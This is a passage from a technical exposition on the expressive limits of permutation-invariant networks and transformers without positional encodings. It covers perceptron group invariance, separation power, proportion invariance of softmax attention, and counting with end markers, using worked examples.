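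   1        10          10%        no           9
   2        45          20%        no          36
   3       120          30%        no          84
   4       210          40%        no         126
   5       252          50%        either     126
   6       210          60%        yes        126
   7       120          70%        yes         84
   8        45          80%        yes         36
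   9        10          90%        yes          9
  10         1         100%        yes          1
```

The last column adds up to 638, so the best accuracy is 638/1,024, or about 62.3%. For even n, the formula is 1/2 + C(n, n/2)/2^(n+1), which is close to 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) when n is large. At length 100 it gives about 54%, only slightly better than guessing. Longer strings make the task harder because the share of a's is usually closer to one half, so the counts give less information about any single token.

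*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) states the same rule for any finite group of transformations. Accuracy is at most the sum of c_p · p over all values of p, where p is the share of an orbit that has its most common label and c_p is the fraction of inputs in orbits with that share.

A last-position readout barely helps with this question. At length 10 its accuracy is limited to about 63.7%, because it identifies the last token but gives only the counts of the other nine, including the first. If the question is whether the string ends with a, the limit is 100%, while an averaging readout is still limited to 62.3%.

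### The cost in squared error

When the target is a number, an invariant predictor outputs the same number c for every member of an orbit. Its average squared error on the orbit is Σ q(z)(f(z) − c)², where f(z) is the target for member z and q(z) is the probability of z within the orbit. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero shows that the error is smallest when c = Σ q(z) f(z), the average of the target over the orbit. The remaining error is the target's variance within the orbit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove this in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, along with a version of the majority rule that weights each input by its probability.

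In the "starts with a" task, the best order-blind prediction for a string of length n with j a's is j/n. The variance of the label within the string's orbit is (j/n)(1 − j/n), which averages ¼(1 − 1/n) over all strings. At length 10 this average is 0.225, compared with an error of 0.25 for always predicting one half. Using the counts reduces the error by a tenth at length 10 and by only a hundredth at length 100.

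Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, derive the same predictor by averaging the target over the whole group. This gives the closest invariant function whenever the distribution of inputs is itself invariant. If f̄ is the average and s is any invariant predictor, the error splits into two parts:

```
error of s  =  ‖f − f̄‖²  +  ‖f̄ − s‖²
```

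Here ‖·‖² is the mean squared size of a function over the inputs. Training can shrink the second term, but no choice of weights affects the first. If the target is invariant, the first term is zero and the symmetry adds no error. For linear models with an invariant target, Elesedy and Zaidi show that averaging a trained predictor over the group strictly lowers its expected test error when the labels are noisy.

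The predictor j/n is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. It gives strings with seven a's a 70% probability of starting with a, and exactly 70% of them do. The classifier based on it is still wrong on about 38% of strings. A trained network may be less well calibrated. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin et al., 2025) proves bounds on the calibration error of symmetric models and finds in experiments that a mismatch between the model's symmetry and the data's can increase that error.

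They also study how such models confuse two kinds of uncertainty, randomness in the data and missing information in the model. In the string task, the input contains the first token, so the answer is not random. But a model that has only the counts treats the answer like the toss of a biased coin.

### When some orderings are more common than others

The figures of 75% and 62.3% depend on all strings being equally likely. If "ab" occurs nine times as often as "ba", a classifier that always answers "starts with a" for this orbit is right 90% of the time. The best squared-error prediction changes from 0.5 to 0.9, and the error within the orbit falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A plain average over the reorderings would still predict 0.5, which is no longer the best prediction. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) defines the best symmetric predictor relative to the distribution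 of inputs. For a group such as S_n, this predictor equals the plain average when that distribution is invariant under the group.

If each multiset of tokens occurs in only one order, the upper limit on an order-blind network's accuracy is 100%. Ordinary prose is closer to this case than to random strings, because most reorderings of a long sentence are not sentences. The loss on such data is therefore much smaller than the count of 2,048 labellings out of 2^1024 suggests.

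Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy limit on printed digits with a network that ignores the eight rotations and reflections of a square. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, so they calculated that the network could be right on at most half of the 6s and 9s, and therefore on at most 90% of all digits. It scored 92.5% overall, with 63.1% on 6s and 76.2% on 9s, while an ordinary convolutional network scored 96.6% overall. They suspect it beat the limit because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. In those fonts the two digits are not in the same orbit, so the limit does not apply to them.

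Even when a symmetric network could in principle reach 100% accuracy, training may not find a good solution. Wang and colleagues use the term extrinsic equivariance for cases where the symmetry turns real inputs into inputs that never occur. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Its network was symmetric under mirror reflection, so it could not tell left from right directly. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so mirrored scenes never appeared in the data and the network could in principle work out the side from the shade. The symmetric network succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary convolutional network.

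## Theorems on what networks with built-in symmetry can tell apart

Strings of ten tokens drawn from a two-token vocabulary form 11 orbits under permutation, and no invariant network can divide them into more classes than that. The question of which designs reach this limit predates transformers. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, studied it for the perceptron, a machine that answers yes or no by comparing a weighted sum of simple features of its input with a threshold. Their main tool was the group invariance theorem, which they also included in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

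### Equal weights for equivalent features

The input is a string of n zeros and ones, and a position is active if it holds a 1. A feature f is itself a yes-or-no function of the string, such as "positions 2 and 5 are both active", with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The perceptron answers yes when

```
sum over features f of  w_f f(x)  >  0
```

where w_f is the weight of feature f. A feature that always equals 1 supplies the threshold.

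Reordering the positions turns features into other features. For example, swapping positions 5 and 7 turns "2 and 5 are both active" into "2 and 7 are both active". Call two features equivalent if some permutation in the symmetry group turns one into the other. Suppose that the set of features contains every equivalent of each of its members, and that some vote over the set computes an invariant property. Then, by the group invariance theorem, a vote over the same features can compute that property while giving equivalent features equal weight.

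The proof sums the votes over all n! reorderings of an input x. If the answer at x is yes, it is also yes at every reordering σx, so all n! votes are positive. For each feature f in the set, f(σx) is the value at x of an equivalent feature in the set, so the vote at σx equals a vote at x with the same weights permuted among equivalent features. Adding the n! votes therefore gives a positive total in which each feature's weight is n! times the average weight of its class. If the answer at x is no, every vote is zero or negative, and so is the total. The averaged weights therefore give the right answer on every input.

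The property "at least two of three positions are active" can be computed by giving the positions weights 2, 3 and 4 and requiring a total above 4.5. Any two of the weights add up to 5 or more, and no single one reaches 4.5. Summing over the six orderings of the weights makes each weight 6 × 3 = 18 and the threshold 6 × 4.5 = 27. Two active positions give 36 and one gives 18, so the equal weights compute the same property.

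The sum must run over a complete group. Gordon, in *Extension of the Group Invariance Theorem for Perceptrons*, points out that shifting a picture on a finite grid eventually pushes part of it off the edge, so the shifts do not form a group. The theorem can then fail. For example, on a row of three cells, let the answer be yes when both end cells are active, which the vote x_1 + x_3 > 1 computes. Every shift that keeps the active cells on the row preserves the answer, because a single active cell always gives no, 110 and 011 both give no, and 101 and 111 cannot move. But no vote with equal weights on the three cells computes this, because 110 and 101 both have two active cells and need different answers. Gordon recovers the theorem by requiring that every cell the answer depends on stay on the grid under every shift. Reordering tokens never pushes one off the end, so the original theorem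 applies to S_n unchanged.

### Parity needs a feature that depends on every position

Parity is the property that an odd number of positions are active. To find out how complicated the features must be, Minsky and Papert reduced all features to one type, the mask. The mask for a set of positions is the product of their x_i, which is 1 when all of them are active and 0 otherwise. Any feature that depends on K positions is a weighted sum of masks on subsets of those positions. For example, "position 1 is active and position 2 is not" is x_1(1 − x_2) = x_1 − x_1x_2. A vote over features that each depend on at most K positions is therefore a vote over masks of size at most K.

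Permutations can turn any set of j positions into any other set of j positions, so all masks of size j are equivalent and may share one weight v_j. If m positions are active, exactly C(m, j) masks of size j equal 1. The vote becomes a function of m alone:

```
P(m) = v_0 + v_1 C(m,1) + v_2 C(m,2) + ... + v_K C(m,K)
```

Since C(m, j) = m(m − 1)...(m − j + 1)/j! is a polynomial of degree j in m, P has degree at most K. For parity, P must be positive at every odd m from 0 to n and zero or negative at every even m. Subtracting a small enough constant from P makes its values at even m negative and keeps those at odd m positive, so the resulting polynomial changes sign n times between 0 and n. A polynomial of degree at most K can change sign at most K times, so K is at least n, and some feature must depend on every position.

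By the same reasoning, the exact feature size for any counting property of a binary string is the number of times the answer changes as m, the number of ones, goes from 0 to n. This is because a polynomial in m of that degree can take the right sign at every count, and it can then be rewritten as a vote over masks.

```
property of ten positions    answer for m = 0 to 10     feature size needed
more than half active        n n n n n n y y y y y               1
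exactly five active          n n n n n y n n n n n               2
an odd number active         n y n y n y n y n y n              10
```

Features that each depend on at most two positions are enough to test whether exactly five positions are active. Add 9 for every active position and subtract 2 for every pair of active positions, and the property holds if the total is at least 25. Four active positions give 36 − 12 = 24, five give 45 − 20 = 25, and six give 54 − 30 = 24. Features that each depend on one position can't test this, because the only invariant properties they can express are thresholds on the number of active positions.

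Masks are a bad way to compute parity, even when every size is allowed. For three positions, the total m − 2C(m,2) + 4C(m,3), where m is the number of ones, is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A larger n needs larger masks, and the weight doubles in absolute value with each step in mask size. Minsky and Papert proved that if the total must exceed 2 for odd strings and stay below 0 for even ones, the shared weight for masks of size j is larger than 2^j in absolute value, which is more than a million at j = 20. They also showed that no mask can be left out, and estimated that storing all 2^n weights takes more space than a plain list of the even strings.

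Features that depend on every position make parity much easier to compute. If the k-th of n features is 1 when at least k positions are active and 0 otherwise, and the weights alternate +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the weighted sum is exactly the parity. The theorem therefore limits how much of the input each feature may ignore, and does not directly apply to attention, where a token's new vector can depend on all the tokens. A later section covers what transformers can do with parity.

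Smaller symmetry groups lead to polynomials in several counts. For example, if the positions are split into two blocks and only reorderings within a block are allowed, the polynomial has two counts, one for each block. Minsky and Papert used groups of this sort to argue that two properties computable with features of size 1 can have an "and" and an "or" that no fixed feature size can compute. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, noticed that the argument gave one pair of properties for "and" and possibly a different pair for "or". They repaired it with a single pair that works for both: "more than half of block 1 is active" and "more than half of block 2 is active".

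The proof for "and" goes roughly as follows. Let s and t be the amounts by which the two counts exceed half of their blocks. If features of some fixed size were enough for blocks of every length, there would be a single nonzero polynomial Q(s, t) that is never negative when s and t are both positive, and never positive otherwise. Let d be the highest power of t in Q, and consider only values of s at which the coefficient of t^d is nonzero, which excludes only a few. For a fixed positive s, Q cannot be positive when t is very negative and cannot be negative when t is very large, so d is odd. For a fixed negative s, Q cannot be positive in either case, so d is even. Since d cannot be both odd and even, no such polynomial exists, and no fixed feature size is enough for blocks of every length.

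### Several layers, and a conjecture about graphs

Averaging the weights works for a perceptron because a perceptron thresholds a weighted sum, but in a network with hidden layers, averaging can change the function the network computes. For example, |x_1 − x_2| does not change when the two inputs are swapped, and a network can compute it as max(0, x_1 − x_2) + max(0, x_2 − x_1), with one hidden unit for each term. Averaging each unit's incoming weights over the swap makes them all 0, so the output is always 0.

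Shawe-Taylor (1989), in *Building symmetries into feedforward networks*, used a different method for networks with several layers. The permutation acts on the hidden units as well as the inputs, and connections that it maps to one another share a weight. In the example, swapping the inputs swaps the two hidden units, which have the same outgoing weight, so the output stays the same. The network is invariant whenever the action on the inputs extends to the whole network in this way.

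Sharing weights also leaves far fewer of them to train. Pacini and colleagues consider networks that take a graph as an n-by-n table of connections. An equivariant linear layer from one such table to another has 15 free weights for any n above 3, while an unrestricted layer for a ten-node graph would have 10,000. Shawe-Taylor trained a network with shared weights to recognise graphs regardless of how their nodes were numbered, and reported that it compared favourably with earlier experiments using standard backpropagation.

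Shared weights may also force a network to treat non-equivalent inputs alike. Shawe-Taylor (1993), in *Symmetries and Discriminability in Feedforward Network Architectures*, proved a theorem characterising exactly when such a "symmetry network" can distinguish two inputs. One consequence concerns graph reconstruction. Deleting each node of a graph separately, along with its connections, gives a collection of smaller graphs, which are recorded without node labels. A triangle gives three connected pairs, while a path of three nodes gives two connected pairs and one unconnected pair. The reconstruction conjecture is that two different graphs with at least three nodes never give the same collection.

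Shawe-Taylor showed that one particular network design can distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs, meaning graphs that differ by more than the numbering of their nodes, if and only if this conjecture, which was open at the time, holds. So even when the design is fully specified, working out which inputs a symmetric network can tell apart can be as hard as a famous problem in combinatorics.

### A recursive description of the identified pairs

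In *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks*, Pacini and colleagues describe the pairs of inputs that a broad class of networks cannot tell apart. Each network alternates equivariant linear layers, which include biases, with a pointwise activation, a function φ applied to each number separately. One example is the ReLU, φ(t) = max(0, t).

The first step is to treat a pair of inputs as a single input. The family identifies α and β if η(α) − η(β) = 0 for every network η in it. This difference is the output of a "twin network", which runs two copies of η side by side and subtracts. The task is now to find the pairs (α, β) for which every twin network outputs zero.

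Suppose a weighted sum of activations, such as c_1 φ(z_1) + c_2 φ(z_2) + ..., is zero for every choice of the weights and biases that produce the z_i. If φ is not a polynomial, the terms must fall into groups in which all the z_i are always equal and the coefficients c_i add up to zero. Two hidden units always have equal z when the difference between two outputs of networks one layer shallower is always zero, so repeating the step reduces the problem to linear equations. Running the whole recursion takes superpolynomial time, but its form is enough to prove general facts.

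Reordered tokens are a case that can be worked by hand. Let each of n tokens be a single number, and let the network apply φ to a scaled and shifted copy of each token and add up the results. It identifies α and β if

```
φ(xα_1 + y) + ... + φ(xα_n + y) − φ(xβ_1 + y) − ... − φ(xβ_n + y) = 0
```

for all x and y. The tokens of α have coefficient +1 and those of β have −1. Terms can cancel only among equal tokens, so every value must occur as often in α as in β. In other words, the network identifies α and β exactly when one is a reordering of the other.

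This can be checked directly for the ReLU. With x = 1 and y = −t, the sum of max(0, α_i − t) over the tokens is a curve in t made of straight pieces. It bends wherever t equals the value of a token, and its slope changes there by the number of tokens with that value. Two inputs with the same curve therefore contain the same tokens, with the same number of copies of each.

When tokens are vectors, suitable weights first map each token type to a different number, and the argument then applies unchanged. The network gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same output, and "dog bites dog" a different one.

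### Activation, depth and width

For a given architecture, all non-polynomial activations have the same separation power, which is the highest possible. A polynomial activation can do worse. With the activation t², the sum over tokens depends only on the total of the tokens and the total of their squares. The inputs 0, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 6 both add up to 9, and their squares both add up to 41, so the network cannot tell them apart. A ReLU network can, because the sum of max(0, token − 5) is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. Some polynomials may reach the maximum separation power, but Pacini and colleagues leave open which ones.

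The biases matter because without them, a network with activation |t| gives the same output for an input and its negative whatever its weights, even though |t| is not a polynomial. For architectures without biases, such as some graph networks, the theory gives only a bound.

Adding layers of the same type never reduces separation power, provided that those layers can copy their input. Applying the ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so a deeper network can insert copying layers and reproduce any shallower one. The same holds for the other activations, since the choice of activation does not affect separation power. After some finite number of repetitions, adding layers no longer increases separation power. The recursion builds the list of input pairs that the network cannot tell apart from a finite collection of sets by unions and intersections, so only finitely many lists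 are possible. Since the list can only shrink as layers are added, it must eventually stop changing.

A second layer can let a network distinguish graphs that it cannot distinguish with one. For example, two trees with six nodes each have a central node with three branches, of lengths 1, 1 and 3 in the first tree and 1, 2 and 2 in the second. Both trees have one node with three neighbours, two nodes with two and three nodes with one. If all nodes start with the same vector and each layer updates a node from its neighbours, then after one layer a node's vector depends only on how many neighbours it has, so summing over the nodes gives the same result for both trees. After a second layer, the central node's vector can also depend on how many neighbours each of its neighbours has. These counts are 1, 1 and 2 in the first tree and 1, 2 and 2 in the second, so the network can tell the trees apart.

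For networks that take a graph's adjacency matrix as input, the number of useful layers is proportional to the number of rounds the Weisfeiler–Leman test needs. When the inputs are tokens whose order has no effect, one hidden layer is enough to separate every pair of inputs that the symmetry allows.

Width, meaning the number of features computed for each token, has no effect on separation power. With one hidden layer, the output of a wide network is a sum of the outputs of networks with one feature per token. If all of these networks give the same output on α and β, so does the sum. Pacini and colleagues prove the result for any depth, whereas earlier results for graph networks had required very wide hidden layers. For each pair of inputs that a wide network can separate, some setting of the narrow network's weights also separates them, but different pairs may need different settings.

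What a network can tell apart depends on how its hidden units respond to the symmetry. If the hidden layer only adds up all the tokens, the network cannot separate 0, 4, 5 from 1, 2, 6, because both total 9. With one hidden unit per token, it separates all orbits. With one hidden unit for each permutation, it does so for every finite group, but ten tokens would then need 10! = 3,628,800 units. For reordered tokens, the additional units don't separate any more inputs.

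### Softmax attention is outside the theorem

The theorem covers pointwise activations, which do not include softmax attention. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on all the scores in row i, and attention then multiplies these weights by values that also depend on the input. Neither step is a linear layer followed by a function applied to each number separately. The facts about depth and width above are therefore not theorems about transformers. The theory also leaves out some equivariant networks used in physics, which combine features by multiplying them.

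One conclusion still carries over to transformers. Setting W_V to zero makes every attention output zero, which leaves only the residual connections and the feed-forward blocks, whose activations are pointwise. With an averaging readout, this is the network in the worked example, divided by n and with a copy of the input added. The conclusion also holds with layer normalisation, as long as different tokens still have different vectors afterwards. The learned table of token vectors allows this for any d of 3 or more.

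An unmasked transformer with an averaging readout can therefore separate any two inputs of the same length that are not reorderings of each other. For inputs of length 10 over two tokens, these transformers can separate all 11 classes of reorderings. Inputs of different lengths need a separate argument because the readout divides by the length n.

### How many labellings a linear readout can produce

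Separation concerns two orbits at a time, but a classifier must label many orbits correctly with one set of weights. Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, counted the labellings that are possible when the features are fixed and only a linear readout can change. The readout outputs yes if w · r > 0, where r is the vector of features and w is the vector of weights. A labelling of P orbits is possible if some w labels every member of every orbit correctly.

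They prove that this happens exactly when some w gives the right answer for the P centroids, where a centroid is the average of an orbit. If w is right on all members of an orbit, it is right on their average. Conversely, if w is right on the centroids, then averaging w over the group produces weights that give every member of an orbit the value w gives to its centroid, so they are right on the whole orbit. Minsky and Papert's proof averages weights over the group in the same way.

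A centroid does not change when any permutation in the group acts on it. All centroids therefore lie in the subspace of vectors that the whole group leaves fixed, and the relevant number of dimensions is the dimension N_0 of that subspace. A formula published by Cover in 1965 then gives the number of possible labellings:

```
2 × [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + ... + C(P−1, N_0 − 1) ]
```

Let the features be a table of ten token vectors with three coordinates each, 30 numbers in all. The table stays the same under every reordering of its rows only if all ten rows are equal, so N_0 is 3. For ten orbits, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 possible labellings out of 1,024. If all 30 dimensions counted, every labelling would be possible. In general, half of all labellings are possible when P is twice N_0, or six orbits here.

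The formula assumes that the centroids are in general position, meaning that any N_0 of them are linearly independent. Token counts can violate this. The strings of length 3 over a, b and c also form ten orbits, and if each token type has its own coordinate, the centroids are the counts divided by 3. But "aaa", "aab" and "abb" contain no c, so their centroids lie in one plane through the origin, and the same happens for other triples. Counting the labellings directly gives 68, while the formula gives 92.

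For strings of length 10 over a and b, the centroids are in general position with N_0 = 2, and the formula gives 22 of the 2,048 invariant labellings. These are the thresholds on the number of a's, in either direction, which matches Minsky and Papert's result for features of size 1 and excludes parity. With features for which N_0 is 11 and the centroids are in general position, all 2,048 labellings are possible. Width therefore strongly affects which labellings a linear readout on fixed features can produce, although it doesn't affect which pairs a family can separate.

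Farrell and colleagues tested the formula on convolutional networks, where the orbit of an image consists of all its shifted versions and N_0 is the number of output channels. They drew 100 random labellings and recorded how many a linear classifier could fit. The results agreed with the formula for a layer with random weights and for early layers of a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, after they changed the image borders to wrap around. With ordinary borders, which break the shift symmetry, the classifier could fit somewhat more labellings. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, reduced the number it could fit, while averaging over the window provably leaves it unchanged.

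## Counts, proportions and sets: what attention's averaging hides

An unmasked transformer with an averaging readout can fail to distinguish inputs of different lengths that other permutation-invariant functions can tell apart. For example, no choice of weights lets it tell "ab" from "aabb", although counting the tokens would be enough to do so. This is because attention returns a weighted average, which stays the same when every token appears twice as often.

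### Multiplying every count by the same factor

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output for any two strings that contain each token in the same proportion. A token's proportion is its count divided by the length of the string. They call this property proportion invariance. For example, "aabb" and "aaabbb" get the same output because both are half a's and half b's, even though the counts in the longer string aren't a whole-number multiple of those in the shorter one.

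For the proof, let n_t be the number of tokens of type t in the first string and γn_t the number in the second. All copies of a type have the same vector, so the attention sum can run over types instead of positions. If s_ut is the score of type u's query against type t's key, then

```
                          sum over t of  n_t exp(s_ut) v_t
output for a token  =    ----------------------------------
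of type u                 sum over t of  n_t exp(s_ut)
```

In the second string, γ multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. A token of type u therefore gets the same new vector in both strings. The feed-forward block, normalisation and residual connections treat each token separately, so each type still has the same vector in both strings at the end of the layer. The same argument applies to each later layer. An averaging readout divides a sum over tokens by the number of tokens, so γ cancels there too. With a last-position readout, the two strings must also end with the same token for their outputs to be guaranteed to match.

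In the network of Pérez and colleagues, an encoder processes the string with unmasked attention, and a decoder then writes the output one vector at a time, starting from a fixed vector. The string reaches the decoder only through attention, so γ cancels again. The proof works for any rule that turns scores into non-negative numbers and divides them by their total. This includes the softmax and average-hard attention, a simplification common in theoretical work that splits the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score.

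Suppose exp(score) is 3 when the query and key both come from a, and 1 for every other pair. Let the value of a be 8 and the value of b be 4.

```
string   each a becomes                 each b becomes             average   sum
ab       (3·8 + 1·4)/(3 + 1)  =  7      (1·8 + 1·4)/2  =  6          6.5      13
aabb     (6·8 + 2·4)/(6 + 2)  =  7      (2·8 + 2·4)/4  =  6          6.5      26
```

Adding up the outputs instead of averaging them would reveal the difference.

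*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the same argument for strings of zeros and ones. Dividing the formula through by the number of zeros leaves only the ratio of ones to zeros, so "10" and "1100" have the same vectors at every layer. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compares a string with the same string written twice. If the task is to count how often the last token occurs, the right answer doubles, but the output of an attention layer without position information stays the same. When the string is one token repeated, a causal mask doesn't help either, as a later section explains.

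A proportion-invariant network cannot compute some properties that do not depend on order. Pérez and colleagues give the example of whether the number of a's is even. The answer is yes for "aabb" and no for "aaabbb", but both strings have the same proportions, so the network gets one of them wrong. Of the 2,046 strings of length 1 to 10 over a and b, it can classify at most 1,927 (94.2%) correctly, by giving the more common answer within each group of equal proportions. The loss is fairly small because half of these strings have length 10, and the best answer for a group usually suits its longest members. If every length were equally likely, short and long strings would conflict more often.

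Averaging preserves information about proportions. To test whether a string has more a's than b's, Pérez and colleagues represent a by +1 and b by −1 and average over the string. The result is the number of a's minus the number of b's, divided by the length, which is positive exactly when the a's are in the majority.

Positional encodings do not fully remove the problem on a machine with fixed precision, because it can store only finitely many different encodings. Adding them therefore has the same effect as using a larger vocabulary in which each token is a symbol paired with an encoding. For example, if the encoding only records whether a position is odd or even, "ab" and "abab" contain the same pairs in the same proportions, so the network gives them the same output.

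### One end marker restores the counts

Now let every string end with a marker token $, which occurs nowhere else. The proportions in "ab$" and "aabb$" are no longer equal:

```
string    share of a   share of b   share of $   share of a / share of $
ab$          1/3          1/3          1/3                 1
aabb$        2/5          2/5          1/5                 2
```

An attention head can compute these shares exactly. Setting W_Q to zero makes all scores equal, so every token gets the same weight. If each token type's value vector has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs the list of shares. The marker occurs once, so its share is 1 divided by the length, and dividing another token type's share by the marker's share gives that type's count.

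Proportion invariance still holds for the marked strings, but it adds no constraint beyond permutation invariance. If one marked string has γ times the counts of another, γ must be 1, because the marker occurs once in both. A transformer with a marker can therefore distinguish any two strings with different counts, whatever their lengths.

A network that only has to compare a count with a fixed number doesn't need the division. To test whether a string has at least two a's, it can subtract twice the marker's share from the share of a and check that the difference is not negative. The difference is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 for "ab$" and 2/5 − 2/5 = 0 for "aabb$". *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by rewriting a condition on counts so that every term has the same power of the length in its denominator, using the marker's count of 1 to fill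 in missing factors. The common denominator is positive, so it does not affect the sign.

Returning the count as a number is harder. In a construction by Yehudai and colleagues, the last token attends almost entirely to the c tokens identical to it, including itself, and gives each a weight of about 1/c. One coordinate of the value vectors is 1 for the last token and 0 for all others, so that coordinate of the output is about 1/c. For the string "aabbaccda", which contains four a's, it is about 1/4. The feed-forward block then has to turn 1/4 into 4. The gap between the scores of matching and other tokens must also grow with the logarithm of the length, because otherwise the many small weights on the other tokens would add up.

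Inverting 1/c takes more hidden units as strings get longer, but the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the length n, not in proportion to n as Yehudai and colleagues conclude. A feed-forward block with the ReLU can only draw a curve made of straight pieces, and its error must stay below one half to identify the right count. Their proof assumes that no straight piece can cover the counts from k − 3 to k, whatever the value of k, but this is false for large k. For example, a straight line through the right values for 97 and 100 gives 98.02 and 99.02 for the counts between them. Near a count of k, one piece can cover about 2√k counts, so about √n pieces are enough for all counts up to n. For 10,000 tokens, the block needs on the order of a hundred hidden units.

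Most sentences contain a word that occurs only once, and that word can act as an accidental marker. Two strings of different lengths can have the same proportions only if every token in the longer one occurs at least twice, because both lists of counts are whole multiples of the same smallest list of whole numbers, and the longer string's multiple is at least 2. The problem therefore affects mainly artificial strings, small vocabularies and inputs built from a few repeated symbols. An accidental marker keeps two particular inputs separable, but it doesn't give the network a fixed reference for counting, because the marker may be a different word in each sentence.

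Some apparent disagreements about whether transformers can count arise from whether the input includes an end marker. Pérez and colleagues and *Transformers need glasses!* leave it out of the encoder's input, and both find that counts are lost. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* and Sälzer and colleagues append the marker and read the answer at its position. With this setup, networks without positional encodings can compute a large class of counting properties, which the next section describes.

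Sälzer and colleagues give "proportion-invariant" as another name for properties that do not depend on token order. Pérez and colleagues define it as a stricter condition, which the property "an even number of a's" does not meet.

### Sequences, multisets, proportions and sets

The comparison between adding, averaging and taking a maximum comes from work on graph neural networks. These networks update each node using its neighbours. The neighbours have no natural order, but several may have the same vector, so they form a multiset. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) asked which multisets a network can tell apart if it applies a function f to each neighbour and then combines the results.

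The sum can distinguish all multisets up to a given size if f is chosen suitably. For multisets of at most nine tokens, f can be 1 for a, 10 for b and 100 for c, so the total for "aab" is 12, and its digits are the counts. With the best possible f, the average distinguishes two multisets exactly when their proportions differ, and the coordinate-wise maximum distinguishes them exactly when they contain different types of token. For example, if f gives each type a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the maximum records only which types are present.

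Each rule divides the inputs more coarsely than the one before. The last column below gives the number of classes each rule produces from the 2,046 strings of length 1 to 10 over a and b.

```
division       what remains            rule       a pair it confuses    classes
sequences      order and counts        none       none                    2,046
multisets      counts                  sum        ab, ba                     65
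proportions    relative counts         average    ab, aabb                   33
sets           which types occur       maximum    ab, aab                     3
```

Each rule also gives the same output for both strings in every pair listed above it. The 33 classes are the different fractions from 0 to 1 with a denominator of at most 10, since a string's share of a's determines its proportions. The three sets are a alone, b alone, and both. A badly chosen f can merge more strings. If it gives a and b the same value, even the sum depends only on the string's length.

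Unique hard attention, another simplification of the softmax, gives all the weight to a single token with the highest score. If no two types of token tie for the highest score, the type of the selected token depends only on which types are present. Extra copies of a token change nothing, and the proof by layers works as before, with sets in place of proportions. An end marker doesn't help here, because the set of types with $ added still doesn't depend on how often the other types occur.

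When attention selects a single token, ties between tokens of different types can make its output depend on order. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* breaks ties in favor of the leftmost token, which gives the network information about order. If all of a head's scores are equal, for example, the head returns the value of the first token, so the network can test whether a string starts with *a*. The paper's statement that networks without masks or position information are permutation-invariant therefore holds only for softmax and average-hard attention.

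*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can compute, and a main difference between them is the form of attention. Three assume hard attention with a single winner, which prevents a head from combining information from the whole input. Another, a programming language called C-RASP, allows only equal-weight averages. The single-winner theories predict that transformers will find it hard to decide whether a binary string has more ones than zeros, even with position information. But Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that learned this task and also solved it for strings longer than those in training. An average is therefore a better model of real attention than a single winner for a task that depends on proportions.

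### Learned weights do not recover the counts

Xu, Hu and colleagues did not analyse attention, whose weights depend on the tokens. Zhang and Xie (2019) showed in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* that these learned weights preserve no more than a plain average does. In their setting, a central node attends to a multiset of neighbours. Softmax attention gives two such multisets the same result for every choice of score function and value function exactly when the central nodes have the same features and the multisets contain the same neighbour features in the same proportions.

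If the counts in one multiset are γ times those in the other, γ cancels and attention gives the same result for both. If some type occurs in only one of the multisets, changing that type's value changes only one of the results, because softmax weights are never zero. If both multisets contain the same types in different proportions, giving every token the same score makes attention a plain average, which differs between the two for suitable values. One step of attention can therefore separate the same multisets as averaging can.

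Averaging can make graphs without node features indistinguishable. Xu, Hu and colleagues used two collections of graphs from Reddit, one with two classes and one with five, and gave every node the same vector. Averaging over identical neighbours returns that same vector, and averaging over the nodes at the end gives every graph the same result. Zhang and Xie ran attention on the same collections, along with repaired versions of attention that keep track of the number of neighbours. The repair in the table multiplies the attention output by that number. Both teams also tried supplying each node's degree, its number of neighbours, as an input feature.

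```
accuracy on test graphs (%)                 two classes    five classes
average                                         50.0           20.0
attention                                       50.0           20.0
average, with degrees as input                  71.2           41.3
attention, with degrees as input                76.7           43.7
sum                                             92.4           57.5
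attention times number of neighbours            92.6           57.2
```

The plain average and plain attention did no better than guessing. Supplying each node's degree, its number of neighbours, should make up for averaging, since the sum is the average times the degree, but it closed only part of the gap. Training therefore does not always make good use of a count supplied in the input, and the same may be true of an end marker in a transformer.

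The repair matters much less when the tokens are varied. In four collections of molecules and proteins, whose nodes do have features, 29% to 57% of neighbourhoods had the same proportions as another neighbourhood of a different size. Multiplying by the number of neighbours raised test accuracy by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points. Xu, Hu and colleagues had already observed that averaging loses nothing when features rarely repeat, and suggested that this is why averaging works well for tasks such as sorting articles by subject.

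## Order-free properties a transformer can and cannot compute

If an unmasked transformer without positional encodings averages its outputs, or takes the output at a marker token, it can decide only counting properties, and not all of them. These are yes-or-no properties that depend only on how often each token occurs. Two standard examples are majority, which asks whether a string has more a's than b's, and parity, which asks whether it has an even number of a's.

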